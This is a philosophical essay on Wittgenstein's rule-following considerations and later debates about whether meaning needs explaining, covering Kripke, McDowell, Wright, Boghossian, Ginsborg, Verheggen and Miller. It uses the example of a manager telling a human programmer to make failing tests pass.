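Wittgenstein returns to the matter in §692, where he asks whether someone can correctly say "When I gave you this rule, I meant you to do this here", even if she did not think of the case when she gave the rule. "Of course it is correct", he replies, because meaning it was not the same as thinking of it. One criterion he gives for judging what a person meant is that she has mastered a technique in arithmetic or algebra and taught someone else to expand a series in the usual way. These are facts about her training and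 teaching, which we could not learn by examining the moment at which she spoke. In §693 he says that nothing is more wrong-headed than calling meaning a mental activity, unless the phrase is as harmless as speaking of an activity of butter when its price rises.

By these standards the manager's complaint is true. She keeps the tests to find faults, people in her trade say "make the tests pass" when they want the product repaired, and she would have said no if the programmer had asked whether to delete the tests. All of this can be true even if she never thought about deletion.

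### The game with dice

In a note beside §70, Wittgenstein imagines someone saying "Shew the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He doesn't answer, but he plainly wants the reader to say no.

This case differs from "+2" in that the words of the order include gambling with dice, which is a game. The pupil's 1004 conflicts with "+2" as everyone who knows arithmetic uses it, so his teacher can appeal to what the sign means. Here the occasion excludes gambling, because the learners are children and adults who want children entertained do not normally want them to gamble. The manager's order is closer to this one than to "+2", at least if the programmer empties the tests, because emptied tests do pass. To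 know what she meant, the programmer has to know what tests are for as well as what her words mean.

One could reply that the man excluded dice tacitly. If this means that he had a separate thought about each unsuitable game, he would have needed one for poker, knife-throwing and every game that nobody has invented yet. This is the picture in §188 of a mind that flies ahead. If it means that he had one general thought, such as "something suitable for children", it may well be true. But that thought is not specifically about dice, so he would still have had to apply it to them, just as the pupil in §186 has to apply "the next but one number".

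Wittgenstein had raised a similar question years earlier in the *Brown Book*, where he asks whether someone who gives the order "Bring me a brick" must be thinking of the other orders with which it contrasts. It seems enough that the speaker's language contains those orders and that he knows how to use them.

In §60 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that a short order is not an abbreviation of a longer one that the speaker really has in mind. If we ask a man who has mentioned his broom whether he meant the broomstick and the brush, he will say that he had not specially thought of either, and Wittgenstein thinks this is the right answer. Someone who hears "Bring me the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it" will ask whether the speaker wants the broom, and why he puts it so oddly. Likewise, if the manager had said "Make the failing tests pass by changing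 the product, without deleting, emptying or skipping any of them", the programmer would mainly have wondered whether someone had done one of those things before.

### McDowell on orders

McDowell's 1984 paper applies his argument against interpretation to orders. He wants to resist the temptation, expressed by a speaker in §431, to think that there is a gulf between an order and its execution which an act of understanding has to fill. The speaker thinks the order by itself is "nothing but sounds, ink-marks".

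In §433 Wittgenstein describes what happens to someone who believes in the gulf. He wants another person to raise an arm, so he raises his own to make the order clear. This seems unambiguous until he asks how the other person knows to make *that* movement. He adds more signs, pointing from himself to the other and making encouraging gestures, and the order, as Wittgenstein puts it, seems to begin to stammer. The manager could get into the same difficulty if she added that she wants the faults repaired and then explained what she means by "repaired". Each addition would be more words, so the gulf would stay as wide as before, and it would seem that no words could express what she really wanted.

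In that case the programmer could only guess at it, as the speaker in §210 thinks a pupil must guess at his teacher's intention. Wittgenstein replies, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." McDowell uses this exchange to reject the idea that the teacher has, beyond her words and examples, something better that she cannot pass on. Wittgenstein makes the same point in §504, where he says that if I ask how I can know what another person means when I have only his signs, I should also ask how *he* can know it, since he has only the signs too.

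In §210 Wittgenstein allows for ordinary guessing, where several ways of taking an explanation occur to a learner and he settles on one. The learner could then ask, and the teacher could and should answer. A programmer guesses in this sense if he cannot tell whether the manager wants the work done today or this month, and picks today. But he isn't guessing when he opens the product's code and starts to look for the fault. On McDowell's view he has simply heard what she asked for, because he knows the language and the trade. This describes the usual case well, but it assumes that the programmer shares the manager's trade. A trainee in his first week might have only the words to go on and might have to guess.

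Someone who gives up the idea of a hidden intention could make the opposite mistake and treat an order as a mere stimulus, which people comply with whenever it leaves them content. Wittgenstein answers this in §460 with the example of a yellow flower, which McDowell also cites. A man told "Bring me a yellow flower" justifies the flower he brings by saying that it gave him a feeling of satisfaction. The person who gave the order can reply that she did not ask for whichever flower would give him that feeling.

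Her feelings would be no better as a test. The manager may be delighted with a report that shows no failures until she learns how the programmer produced it, but her delight does not mean she ordered the deletion. A genuine repair might also annoy her if it took a week. Wittgenstein observes in §441 that an event can stop my wish without fulfilling it, and that I might not have been satisfied if my wish had been fulfilled.

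An order is fulfilled by the act it describes, and Wittgenstein treats this in §458 as a remark about grammar. Crane, a philosopher of mind, objects that such grammatical investigations do not help us understand intentionality, the way mental states are about things. He recommends philosophers' substantive accounts of how we experience our thoughts. Hacker calls the criticism misconceived and the proposed remedy unintelligible.

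Crane is right that we can't tell from the remark about grammar alone whether the manager excluded deletion, since we first have to know what she meant by "make the tests pass". But a description of her experience would help even less, because none of her experience involved deletion. To find out what she meant, we look at what she and her colleagues use tests for.

### Intentions and other states of mind

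Kripke's sceptic can challenge the claim that the manager's words were loose but her intention was exact and excluded deletion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian noticed that the sceptic's arguments use only the fact that something has content, so they would apply to anything that has it, whether a sentence or a state of mind. The sceptic can therefore suggest that the manager intended the programmer to *quepair* the product, which means to repair it if the order came before today and to delete its tests if the order came today or later. Until now she has been satisfied when people repaired the product, but this fits both intentions.

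McDowell takes up this extension of the problem in "Intentionality and Interiority in Wittgenstein" (1991) and "Meaning and Intentionality in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy" (1992), which he reprinted together in 1998. The later paper contains the "master thesis", that nothing in the mind settles what accords with it until someone interprets it. If true, this would apply to wishes, expectations and beliefs as well as to rules. A man who wants a Bolivar cigar (the Stanford Encyclopedia's example) would have something in his mind that a different cigar might satisfy equally well, depending on how he interpreted it.

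McDowell thinks people accept the thesis because they picture what is in the mind as being like a signpost regarded merely as a painted board, which points nowhere until someone interprets it. If an intention were like this, it would need an interpretation, and so would the interpretation. But we say which intention a person has by saying what would carry it out. A state that could be an intention either to open the window or to shut it, depending on how I interpreted it, would not yet be an intention to do either.

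His example in the 1991 paper is an intention to type a full stop. He can form it only because he takes part in the practices of writing, but once he has formed it, the intention alone determines what would carry it out. His later judgements are not needed, since he might forget what a full stop is. He was replying to Crispin Wright, who held that a person's best judgement about his intention helps to settle what it is.

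Wittgenstein uses chess to explain how an intention can depend on a practice and still cover cases that nobody has considered. In §197 he says that I undoubtedly now want to play chess, but chess is the game it is because of all its rules, so it seems my intention must contain them all. He says the connection between "Let's play a game of chess" and the rules is made in the list of rules, in the teaching of the game and in "the day-to-day practice of playing". If I suggest a game without thinking about castling, I still mean a game that allows castling. Similarly, the manager could give her order without thinking about deletion and mean by it what people in her business do about failing tests.

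The suspicion of platonism that Zalabardo and Marie McGinn raise applies here too. Another difficulty is that the full stop is an unusually clear-cut example. Anyone who can type knows what would carry out the intention, and borderline cases hardly ever arise. A more general intention may determine much less.

Wittgenstein allows for this at §465. He says that an expectation determines whether any given event would fulfil it, "unless the expression of the expectation is indefinite", for instance because it leaves several possibilities open. McDowell can accept this exception. He holds that a definite intention needs no interpretation to fix what accords with it, which does not commit him to saying that every intention is definite.

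### Whether dispositions come back

Wittgenstein's talk of what the teacher would have replied sounds like the dispositional theory that Kripke attacked. If "I meant 1002" amounts to "I would have answered '1002'", then perhaps her disposition to give that answer is the fact that constitutes her meaning 1002. §684 gives some support to this reading. Wittgenstein discusses a person who says whom he meant a drawing to represent. The person's words imply that he would have given a particular answer if asked at the time. Wittgenstein says that although this is only conditional, we do learn something about the past from it.

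However, a constitutive fact has to be one we can state without using the notions of meaning or rule, and Wittgenstein's conditional uses them. In it, someone asks the teacher which number *should* come next, she understands the question, and she answers it with "1002". Without those notions, we are left with the claim that certain sounds would have caused her to make certain other sounds, which could also be true of a well-trained parrot.

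What she would have said can also differ from what she meant, since she might have made a slip and still have meant 1002. If the programmer had asked the manager what colour to use for the message that all the tests had passed, she would have said green. It doesn't follow that she meant him to make it green when she gave the order, because she would have been answering a new question.

The conditional that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked is better taken as one criterion among several for what she meant. Usually we are sure of it because we already know that she has mastered "+2" and was teaching it. We therefore explain her answer by what she meant, which is the reverse of the explanation a dispositional theory needs. For the same reason, the conditional does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who will ask what makes it true that she had mastered "+2" and not some rule that merely resembles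 it. Quietists can admit this, since they never offered the conditional as the fact behind her meaning.

It remains odd that the manager can so easily say "I didn't mean that" without first studying her past behaviour. Wright, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thought that any account of meaning has to explain how people can speak with such effortless authority about states like these. On his view, the states have no distinctive feel and, like dispositions, must fit what people say and do in situations they haven't yet considered.

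Wittgenstein illustrates this authority with a man who is in pain, hears someone tuning a piano, and says "It'll stop soon". The man later explains that he was thinking of the noise. Wittgenstein asks in §682 whether the man is observing a connection that already existed or making one with these words, and replies, "Can't I say both?" If what the man says is true, there was a connection, and he would have given the same explanation at the time. But he did not discover the connection by inspecting a memory. We ordinarily accept what people say they meant without asking for evidence.

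We don't always accept a speaker's account of what she meant, though. *The colour flows back*, an essay on intention in literature and everyday action, follows Frank Cioffi in arguing that when a person's words clash with the sense we make of her actions, we favour one criterion of her intention over another. Suppose the manager deleted failing tests herself twice last month to meet a deadline, and recommended the trick to the programmer. After customers complain, she says she never meant him to do such a thing. He has good reason not to believe her. If her past conduct counted less strongly against her, the evidence might be evenly balanced, and more evidence of the same ordinary kind, such as an old message to a colleague, might or might not settle the question.

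### Cases about which she had no view

Sometimes there is no answer to what someone meant, for reasons unrelated to Kripke's argument. In §80 Wittgenstein imagines a chair that vanishes when he goes to fetch it, reappears so that he can touch it, and then vanishes again. We have no rules ready for saying whether this is a chair, but we don't miss them, and we still mean something by the word. In §88 he says that "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well as an explanation. A man who stops within a step of the spot has done what he was told, and one who crosses the street has not. At some distances in between, there is no answer to whether he has complied, because the speaker never had a boundary in mind.

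An example from §189 shows that such gaps need not be faults. The formula *y* = *x*² gives one value of *y* for each value of *x*, so when *x* is 3, *y* is 9. For the same *x*, the formula *y* ≠ *x*² allows every number except 9. Someone may understand this second formula perfectly and still be unable to say which number it yields. The manager's order resembles the second formula, since it rules out deletion but leaves open which of several possible repairs the programmer should make.

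This ordinary indeterminacy arises because the person who gave the order had no view, or had conflicting wishes. The sceptic's indeterminacy is supposed to remain whatever she thought or wished, and to affect every case equally. Asking a question removes the ordinary kind. If the programmer asks whether he may change the payment system and the manager says no, he then knows that he may not. The sceptic would raise the same doubt about the word "no". Wittgenstein says in §87 that an explanation serves to prevent misunderstandings that would occur without it, and not every misunderstanding one can imagine. So the manager is not at fault for failing to mention quepairing.

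The fact that she had no view about some cases therefore does not show that nothing settles what she meant about any case. We recognise the unsettled cases by contrast with settled ones, such as deletion. This does not refute Kripke's Wittgenstein, who can draw the same contrast by saying that we may properly assert "She meant him not to delete them" but nothing comparable about the unsettled cases.

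She also clearly did not mean the programmer to empty the tests, or to make the product recognise the test data and return the expected results without doing the work, because she could then no longer use the tests to find out whether the product works. But suppose one of the failing tests is out of date, and checks invoices against last year's tax rate while the product correctly uses this year's. If the team routinely corrects old tests, the programmer can take her order to include correcting this one, although she never thought of it. If only the testing department may alter tests, he should ask that department to correct it.

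He may even be right to delete a test. If one checks a feature that the company has since withdrawn, and the team normally removes such tests, then her order calls for deleting it. She meant that he shouldn't hide faults by deleting tests, but she didn't mean that he should never delete one. Wittgenstein warns in §62 that "it is not clear everywhere what should be called the 'point' of an order". We can say that giving light is essential to a lamp and being an ornament is not, but the boundary between the essential and the inessential isn't always clear. Here the point is clear enough, because she uses the tests to find faults in what the company sells, and the company no longer sells this feature.

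But suppose the only repair the programmer can finish tonight would halve the product's speed. The manager wanted the tests to pass tonight and the product to stay fast. She had never weighed one wish against the other, and which she would have put first depends on who had complained to her most recently. Nothing in her training, her earlier orders or the customs of the office decides between the two wishes either. In this case, she meant him neither to accept the slower product nor to refuse it.

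The manager may say the next morning that she obviously meant speed to come first. In §76, Wittgenstein says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, Wittgenstein could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one at all. The manager's statement likewise draws a new boundary. The programmer should respect it from now on, but it does not show that he disobeyed her the night before. If he had telephoned her that night to ask what she meant, she would have had to decide whether speed came first.

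## Whether refusing to explain meaning is justified, 1989 to 2026

On the quietist view, what the manager meant by "Make the failing tests pass" is evident from her training, her trade and what she and her colleagues use tests for, and it needs no deeper fact behind it. A reader may accept this as an account of how people find out what she meant and still ask what makes it true that she meant the programmer to repair the product, not to quepair it. That question remains even if Kripke misread Wittgenstein throughout. Someone who refuses to answer it needs a reason, because failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none is needed.

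### The question without Kripke's Wittgenstein

In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) admitted that he had come to despair of finding a satisfactory interpretation of Wittgenstein, and he assessed Kripke's argument on its own merits. He took Kripke's demand about correctness to require only that whatever gives a word its meaning settles which applications of it are correct.

Colin McGinn had taken the demand to be that a speaker should mean now what she meant before. Boghossian replies that even a crazy theory would pass that test, provided it specified what she means at each time. He thinks a theory must explain how her meaning something by a word at a given moment makes some uses of it correct at that same moment. This question does not depend on the sceptic's story about past sums, and it can be stated without mentioning interpretation.

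Boghossian concluded that facts about meaning are real, independent of our judgements, and not reducible to facts of another kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks Kripke could have excluded this view only by showing that such facts are inherently queer, which Kripke did not do. Boghossian applies the view to thoughts because he finds it implausible that the meaning of words is irreducible. He therefore agrees with the quietists that there is no constitutive fact, but he offers this as a philosophical theory, not as the removal of a confusion.

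In his 2007 paper, Wright divides the question into three conditions that must hold for a rule to guide anyone. The objectivity condition is that a rule has its requirements before anyone recognises them. If "+2" came to require 1002 only when the teacher gave her verdict, she would not be following anything when she gave it. The relevance condition is that there is a fact about which rule someone has accepted, even though everything she has so far written, said and explicitly thought fits many rules. Kripke asks whether there is such a fact. The epistemological condition is that she can usually tell, without effort, what that rule requires at each step.

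A quick answer to the question about objectivity is that accord is an internal relation. Asking what settles that "+2" requires 1002 would then be like asking what settles the shape of a geometrical figure, which has that shape because it is that figure. Wright notes that McDowell made this reply about intentions in 1991, but thinks it only moves the question. A person can create a figure by drawing it. The question becomes how a person can create something that carries instructions for situations they aren't thinking about at the time, what gives it one content and not another, and how that content gets into the minds of the people who will follow it.

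Wright's restatement relies partly on a premise that McDowell rejects, that learners have to interpret explanations. Wright says that any explanation of a rule is open to conflicting interpretations, which is a difficulty only if that premise is true. But someone who agrees with McDowell that pupils simply catch on can still wonder how a child who has written a few hundred numerals comes to have a standard for numerals that nobody will ever write.

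### Facts that philosophers still propose

Some philosophers have tried to meet the challenge by finding the fact. David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some candidate meanings are objectively more natural than others, and that the best theory of what a speaker means will give her words the most natural meanings that fit her use of them. Green is a more natural property than grue because green things resemble one another more than grue things do. Quadding is less natural than adding because its definition has to join two different procedures with an "or".

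The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several difficulties with this appeal to naturalness. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature. Another difficulty is that a woman who knows what she means by "+" has not inferred it from information about which properties are natural. James Shaw's 2023 version uses only the ordinary notion of regularity. He holds that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications we make". This is closer to how a teacher would defend writing 1002 after 1000 when adding 2. But a "good" application is a correct one, so Shaw starts from cases in which the word already has a standard of correctness.

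Jared Warren returned to dispositions in 2020. He says Jones means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, Jones is stably disposed to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or a mind-altering chemical in the air interferes with his thinking. His disposition is stable if the proportion of his answers that differ from the sum approaches zero as he does more addition problems.

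Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object in their encyclopedia entry that all this could be true of someone who means a quus-like function and keeps getting it wrong. Warren can reply that there is no such person, since his theory implies that anyone who answers like this means addition. A better test is Smith, who always forgets to carry, even when sober and well rested. Warren seems forced to say either that she does not mean addition or that a muddle about carrying makes a situation abnormal. If he chooses the second, he needs to explain why it counts as a muddle. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, reports a more general version of this objection by Andrea Guardo, who asks what justifies counting only the dispositions that yield no mistakes, as such theories do.

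None of these proposals has won general acceptance, but this gives the quietists only limited support, because even refuting all of them would not show that there is nothing to explain.

### Castling, and calling something red

In his 2007 paper, Wright looks for a better reason for refusing to explain meaning. As he reads Wittgenstein, people's agreement about a particular case does not constitute what a rule requires there, because a whole community can be mistaken. A rail that runs on ahead of us does not constitute it either. Wittgenstein adds that there would be no rules if people did not broadly agree in their judgements, but he explains no further. Wright asks, "How can he possibly have thought that this was enough?"

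In a 1989 paper, Wright tried to say more than Wittgenstein had, suggesting that some judgements about what a rule requires are true because competent people would make them in the best conditions. In 2007, he asked instead whether Wittgenstein had a sound reason to stop explaining, and found one in the remark at §219, "I obey the rule blindly."

He starts with a rule that nobody follows blindly. In Wright's slightly simplified version, a chess player who wonders whether she may castle could reason like this:

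- Rule: if neither my king nor this rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or any of those squares, I may castle.
- Premise: neither has moved, the squares are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or any of them.
- Conclusion: I may castle now.

Wright calls this the modus ponens model, after the logical term for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". In this model, the player's knowledge of the rule is separate from her knowledge of the board. A beginner who had never heard of castling could check that the premise about the board is true.

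A player who castles illegally may understand the rule but have forgotten that she moved the rook earlier. Wright thinks that understanding a rule, whatever the rule, is never enough by itself to guarantee a correct answer, since even someone continuing a number series in her head has to remember where she has got to. The facts about what a rule requires therefore can't just be the facts about which acts are correct, because those also depend on the circumstances. In chess we can still isolate the rule's contribution by stating it as a conditional.

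Wright then tries to fit the word "red" into the same form:

- Rule: if something is …, it is correct to call it "red".
- Premise: this tomato is ….
- Conclusion: it is correct to call this tomato "red".

Only "red" can fill the gaps. Writing "the colour of ripe tomatoes" would not help, because the speaker would still have to recognise that colour when she saw it. So on this model a child could judge that the premise was true only if she already had the concept red. Learning the word would then be like learning a foreign name for something she could already think about. Wittgenstein finds this picture in Augustine, who he says describes the child as if it already had a language, "only not this one" (§32). Wright reads Wittgenstein as holding that, for a wide class of concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word.

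If so, the model fails for "red" and for other basic cases, such as the simplest steps in a series. Wright compares someone who follows a basic rule "blindly" with a blind man finding his way through a strange place, with no prior view of his surroundings to guide him. Similarly, the speaker who calls the tomato red has not first judged, using other concepts, that the conditions for using the word hold. Wright does not use "blindly" to mean "immediately", since a sighted woman can see at once that there is a chair in front of her without judging blindly.

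Wright concludes that, in basic cases, a speaker does not derive her use of a word from knowledge of the rule, unlike a chess player, who derives her move from the rule for castling. "The knowledge is the competence", he writes, and he takes this to be Wittgenstein's view. We can still say that the speaker knows the rule for "red", because she uses the word intentionally and accepts correction, and what she says can be true or false and can give her reasons for other beliefs. Complicated rules also depend on basic ones. To castle, for example, the chess player has to recognise that a square is empty.

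Wright had spent years looking for a constructive answer, so his concession to quietism is considerable. Platonists and those who believed in communal verdicts disagreed about the nature of the facts a speaker supposedly tracks when she applies a word. If nobody tracks such facts in the basic case, they have nothing to disagree about. Wright concludes that the question itself was bad, as was the platonist's answer, so Wittgenstein had no duty to find a better answer.

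But Wright's argument does not remove the whole challenge. It depends on the view that language makes most of our thought possible, which he acknowledges many philosophers of mind no longer feel obliged to accept. It also does more to meet the epistemological condition than the relevance condition. If knowing the rule for "red" is being competent with the word, there is no puzzle about how a speaker consults the rule. But someone competent with a grue-like word, which applied to red things now and to blue things after some future date, would so far have said all the same things, perhaps just as blindly. To say which competence a speaker has, we still have to mention red. Wright gives a good reason to deny that knowledge of a rule always underlies competence, but he does not explain what makes someone competent with one rule rather than another.

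Wright also recognises that ordinary speech counts against his view. If someone asks why I think a tomato is red, I can answer "because of the way it looks", which sounds like a reason. Wright thinks that anyone who insists it is a reason must accept the account of experience in McDowell's book *Mind and World* (1994). On that account, experience already has conceptual content, so the tomato's looking red can support the judgement directly, without a rule linking looks to words. Wright doubts that McDowell can hold this view consistently with Wittgenstein's lessons about rules. If an experience has its content before anyone judges anything, the concept red seems to apply to the tomato without anyone applying it, which sounds like platonism again. So McDowell may not be able to use Wright's reason for quietism.

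### Boghossian's regress and Miller's reply

In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) finds a difficulty even in cases like castling, where Wright's model works. His example is the rule of answering any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. He says that someone who follows a rule has accepted it, and that she acts correctly, relative to it, if she does what it requires when the occasion arises. Her acceptance also explains her reply and rationalizes it, meaning that it makes the reply reasonable from her own point of view, even if the rule is a bad one. For example, a gambler who always bets on black after a long run of reds is not justified, but we can see why he does it.

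If a scientist programmed a woman's brain so that she answered every email like a zombie, she would not be following the rule "answer every email", because the rule would not be her reason for replying. Boghossian thinks a calculator also meets every condition for following a rule except the condition that the rule rationalize what it does, because a calculator does not act for reasons.

The natural suggestion is that she accepts the rule by forming a general intention to answer such emails at once. Boghossian takes this suggestion from Wright's earlier work and thinks it can answer Kripke's challenge, as long as we let thoughts have content without reducing that content to anything else. Kripke would reply that the symbols we think in need rules to give them meaning, so the intention presupposes the ability it was meant to explain. Boghossian answers that people don't follow rules for mental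 symbols that they have no access to and that, for all they know, don't exist.

There is still a question that Wittgenstein asks at §219. He considers the thought that a rule, once it has a particular meaning, traces the lines along which we are to follow it "through the whole of space". He does not ask how the rule got its meaning, as Kripke's sceptic would. He asks, "But if something of this sort really were the case, how would it help?" Boghossian suggests that it would not help because the woman still has to apply her general intention to the email in front of her. His argument runs:

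1. She intends to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as she receives it.
2. She notices that this is such an email.
3. From these she infers that she should answer it now.
4. To infer is itself to follow a rule, in this case one for passing from "If C, do A" and "C" to "do A".
5. If accepting a rule is always having a general intention, she has to apply the intention in (4) to the present case, which takes another inference.
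6. This inference also follows a rule, and so on without end.

This problem differs from the regress of interpretations because it would keep her from ever replying even if her intention is about emails and not about some quus-like class of messages.

Reiland lists three claims we could deny to avoid the problem: that accepting a rule is a state with content, such as an intention; that following a rule takes an inference; and that inferring is following a rule. Boghossian suggests that we could give up only the first, but he finds nothing to replace it. A disposition to reply would not make the reply reasonable from the woman's point of view, and a process in her brain below the level of her own reasons would face the same problems as a disposition. He calls the result an antinomy because we can neither make sense of following a rule nor do without it. The only solution he sees is to treat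 following a rule as primitive, with no inference in it.

Miller defended this escape in 2015, drawing on McDowell. He takes "blindly" in §219 to mean that nothing further comes between accepting a rule and applying it. A woman who has accepted the email rule and sees an email needs no additional rule to get from these to her reply, because her training in following rules of this kind has given her the ability to do it. Miller says that a trained speaker likewise does not need a prior concept and a rule for applying it in order to use "red".

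One might object that this turns a rational step into a mere effect of training. Miller replies that the objection would be serious if the intention could cause the reply in some freakish way, for example if the thought of her backlog made the woman's hand jerk and hit "send", but that custom and training exclude such cases. Reiland objects that the woman takes her intention and the new email to *support* replying, and that an appeal to the right sort of causes leaves this out. Reiland would sooner deny that a person who infers is following a rule of inference.

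Miller and Reiland may not be far apart. If the woman's colleague asks why she is typing, she will say that an email has just come and that she answers emails straight away. She is treating the email and her policy as reasons for replying, without mentioning a rule of inference. Miller is right that the step requires no further rule, and Reiland is right that we should call it reasonable and not just well-trained. Neither explains what it is to take one thing to support another. But the regress gives us a reason not to expect a further rule to explain it, because she would have to apply that rule too.

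### McDowell's and Stroud's defences

Critics often suspect quietists of laziness. McDowell (2009), in *Wittgensteinian Quietism*, accepts the label to the extent that Wittgenstein aims to give philosophy peace. He rejects the reading that Wittgenstein found positive philosophical work to be necessary and then used quietism as an excuse not to do it. His example is again the signpost. If it seems mysterious that anybody could learn the way from one, Wittgenstein removes the mystery by reminding us of things we already knew. McDowell adds that this is hard work, because it requires engaging accurately and sympathetically with the frame of mind in which a theory seems necessary.

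This answers the charge of laziness. Whether it answers Wright depends on whether his questions come only from such a frame of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell suggested elsewhere that they do, and that once we leave that frame of mind, the question of how meaning is possible is no longer urgent and perhaps no longer makes sense. Miller and Sultanescu reply that this reasoning may assume that a question makes sense only if it could have a reductive answer, one stated without mentioning meaning.

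Barry Stroud defends the refusal to explain meaning by arguing that the sceptical paradox expresses "an unsatisfiable demand". The demand is for facts that people could recognise without already speaking a language, and for rules that would tell them what it was correct to say, given those facts. Such rules would have to "get us into language in the first place". But someone who understood no language could not understand these rules, or any further rules that explained them. Stroud concludes that we cannot explain meaning and understanding "from outside", that is, without saying that the people concerned mean or understand something.

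Stroud is right that no instruction could be the source of all understanding, but not every explanation is an instruction. Water is water because of its molecules, and people can drink it without knowing anything about them. Similarly, a fact about speakers might constitute what they mean without instructing them. Warren's dispositions would be an example if they did constitute meaning. The encyclopedia makes the related criticism that a philosopher can ask what makes standards of correctness possible without assuming that anything instructs the speaker.

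Stroud's argument, Boghossian's regress and Wright's discussion of "red" justify the quietist in refusing to look for something that a speaker knows before she is competent and that tells her how to go on. They do not rule out finding a constitutive fact that plays no such role. The quietist can only cite the poor record of attempts so far against that possibility, and should say so. But such a fact would matter less to the original dispute. The teacher already knows that she meant 1002, and the pupil could learn it from her, whether or not a scientist later discovers what their understanding consists in.

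A quietist can also allow that meaning depends on the rest of the world. Boghossian has argued, from the fact that our dispositions are finite, that if we mean anything definite, two people could be alike in every respect that does not involve meaning and still mean different things. In 2024 Anandi Hattiangadi argued for a similar view about thought and the physical world. A quietist does not have to accept this surprising view. She can say that the manager would have meant something else only if the manager, her history or her surroundings had been different, and deny only that we can turn this into an account of what the manager meant that does not mention meaning.

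### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

Hannah Ginsborg thinks that quietism is unavoidable at some point but that McDowell adopts it too early. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, objects that McDowell describes the person who writes 1002 as putting into practice her understanding of "Add 2". But §185 continues a story that begins at §143 with a child copying numerals. That child learns to write the natural numbers before anyone teaches him signs such as "+1", so he cannot be applying his understanding of them. McDowell might say that the child has grasped the rule without having a sign for it. Ginsborg answers that children first come to grasp such rules by copying and counting.

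Ginsborg thinks that Kripke, Wright and McDowell all assume that we can recognise the correct next step in a series, if at all, only by seeing that it accords with a rule we have grasped. She denies this. In her view, 1002 simply fits after …, 996, 998, 1000, and a pupil can see that it fits without having any rule in mind. A simpler case is a game in which an adult claps and a one-year-old should clap in return. It is implausible that the baby has grasped the rule "Clap after the other person does", but Ginsborg thinks the baby may still take her own clap to be appropriate. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity.

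If she is right, the pupil can answer the sceptic. He may not be able to prove that he was following "add 2" rather than some similar deviant rule, but he can say that 1002 is called for now, given what he wrote before. Similarly, a child who learns "red" is continuing a pattern of utterances and red objects, spread over a long time, and comes to see each new use as appropriate given the earlier ones.

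Ginsborg's point about learning is convincing for the child who copies numerals, but less so for the pupil of §185, who has done exercises with "+2" up to 1000 and passed the tests. By then we would ordinarily say that he has learnt the rule, or at least that he seemed to have.

Her full theory of meaning combines this attitude with dispositions. To mean something by "table" is to be disposed to respond to certain things with the word, and to take each such response as appropriate. This reply to quietism comes closer than any other to supplying a fact that constitutes meaning, because appropriateness in her sense does not presuppose meanings or rules.

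But the deviant pupil has the attitude too, since he thinks that 1004 fits what he wrote before. Ginsborg says that it does not fit. If that is because most of us are disposed to write 1002, she faces the usual objections to dispositions. If it is simply true, she has explained the rule by a primitive fact about what fits what. Reiland reports a related worry, that the sceptic could ask whether the pupil takes his step to be correct or only *quorrect*, meaning correct until some date and not correct afterwards. Ginsborg answers that correctness is a special case that the sceptic cannot treat in this way, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more to make this plausible.

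Reiland also doubts that she can account for deliberate misuse. A man who calls a table an artwork to deceive a friend uses "artwork" with its ordinary meaning, but he is not exercising a disposition to say it in front of artworks, and he doesn't take his use to be correct. Reiland concludes that her theory suits conceptual thought and continuing a series better than it suits the use of words. Even for thought and series, it describes how competence begins better than it explains what makes that competence a competence with one rule.

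### Verheggen's condition on having a language

Claudine Verheggen agrees with the quietists that we cannot explain meaning in other terms, but she thinks philosophers can still look for conditions that anyone who means something has to meet, provided these are not "even remotely trivial". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she develops one such condition from Donald Davidson's work, which is that nobody has a language or thoughts without having interacted with a second person and with features of a world they share. She argues that a speaker needs to be aware that she may be mistaken, and can gain this awareness only by communicating with someone else about things around them both.

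Verheggen requires only that a speaker has used some of her words to communicate, so two people could meet this condition without meaning the same things by their words. On communitarian views, by contrast, a person with a first language means by her words what some community means by them.

If Verheggen's condition is right, it is informative, because it implies that a man who has lived alone all his life and keeps a calendar has no language and no thoughts. This is hard to accept if he corrects his own notches. Verheggen could reply that we describe him as correcting them only because we imagine him thinking as we do. But he at least behaves like someone who knows he can be mistaken, and she needs to show why that awareness could not begin with such behaviour.

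Her condition also does not answer the relevance question. The teacher and the pupil who writes 1004 have both talked to many people about many things, yet they still mean different rules by "+2". Verheggen does not claim otherwise. In her view, we cannot explain standards of correctness without presupposing that people are already committed to them. If she is right, she tells us something about how people become competent, but she does not offer a constitutive fact behind their competence.

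### Miller's book and the latest replies

Miller (2024), in *Wittgenstein and the possibility of meaning*, extends his reply to Boghossian into an answer to Kripke. He argues that to understand an expression is to intend to exercise one's ability to use it in accordance with the relevant standard. On this view, Jones understands "+" because he can add and intends to use the sign for adding. In the November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Miller describes his own view and adds that it is "a primitive, sui generis fact about Jones" that this intention involves addition and not quaddition.

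Kripke called the suggestion of a primitive state desperate and mysterious. Miller makes it less so by connecting the state with things we already know about. Like Baker and Hacker, he relies on an ability, which need not contain a list of the occasions on which it is exercised. Jones also belongs to a species whose members respond similarly to training, so general facts of nature all but guarantee that his lessons will succeed. But Miller does not try to supply a constitutive fact. He identifies Jones's intention by mentioning addition, and the training Miller has in mind is training in following rules.

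The account works better for people who already have a good deal of language than for beginners. A child learning "red" would have to intend to use it for red things, but if Wright is correct, she cannot think about red things as such until she can use the word. Miller could say that she acquires the ability and the intention together, which seems plausible, but then the intention does not explain how she came to understand the word.

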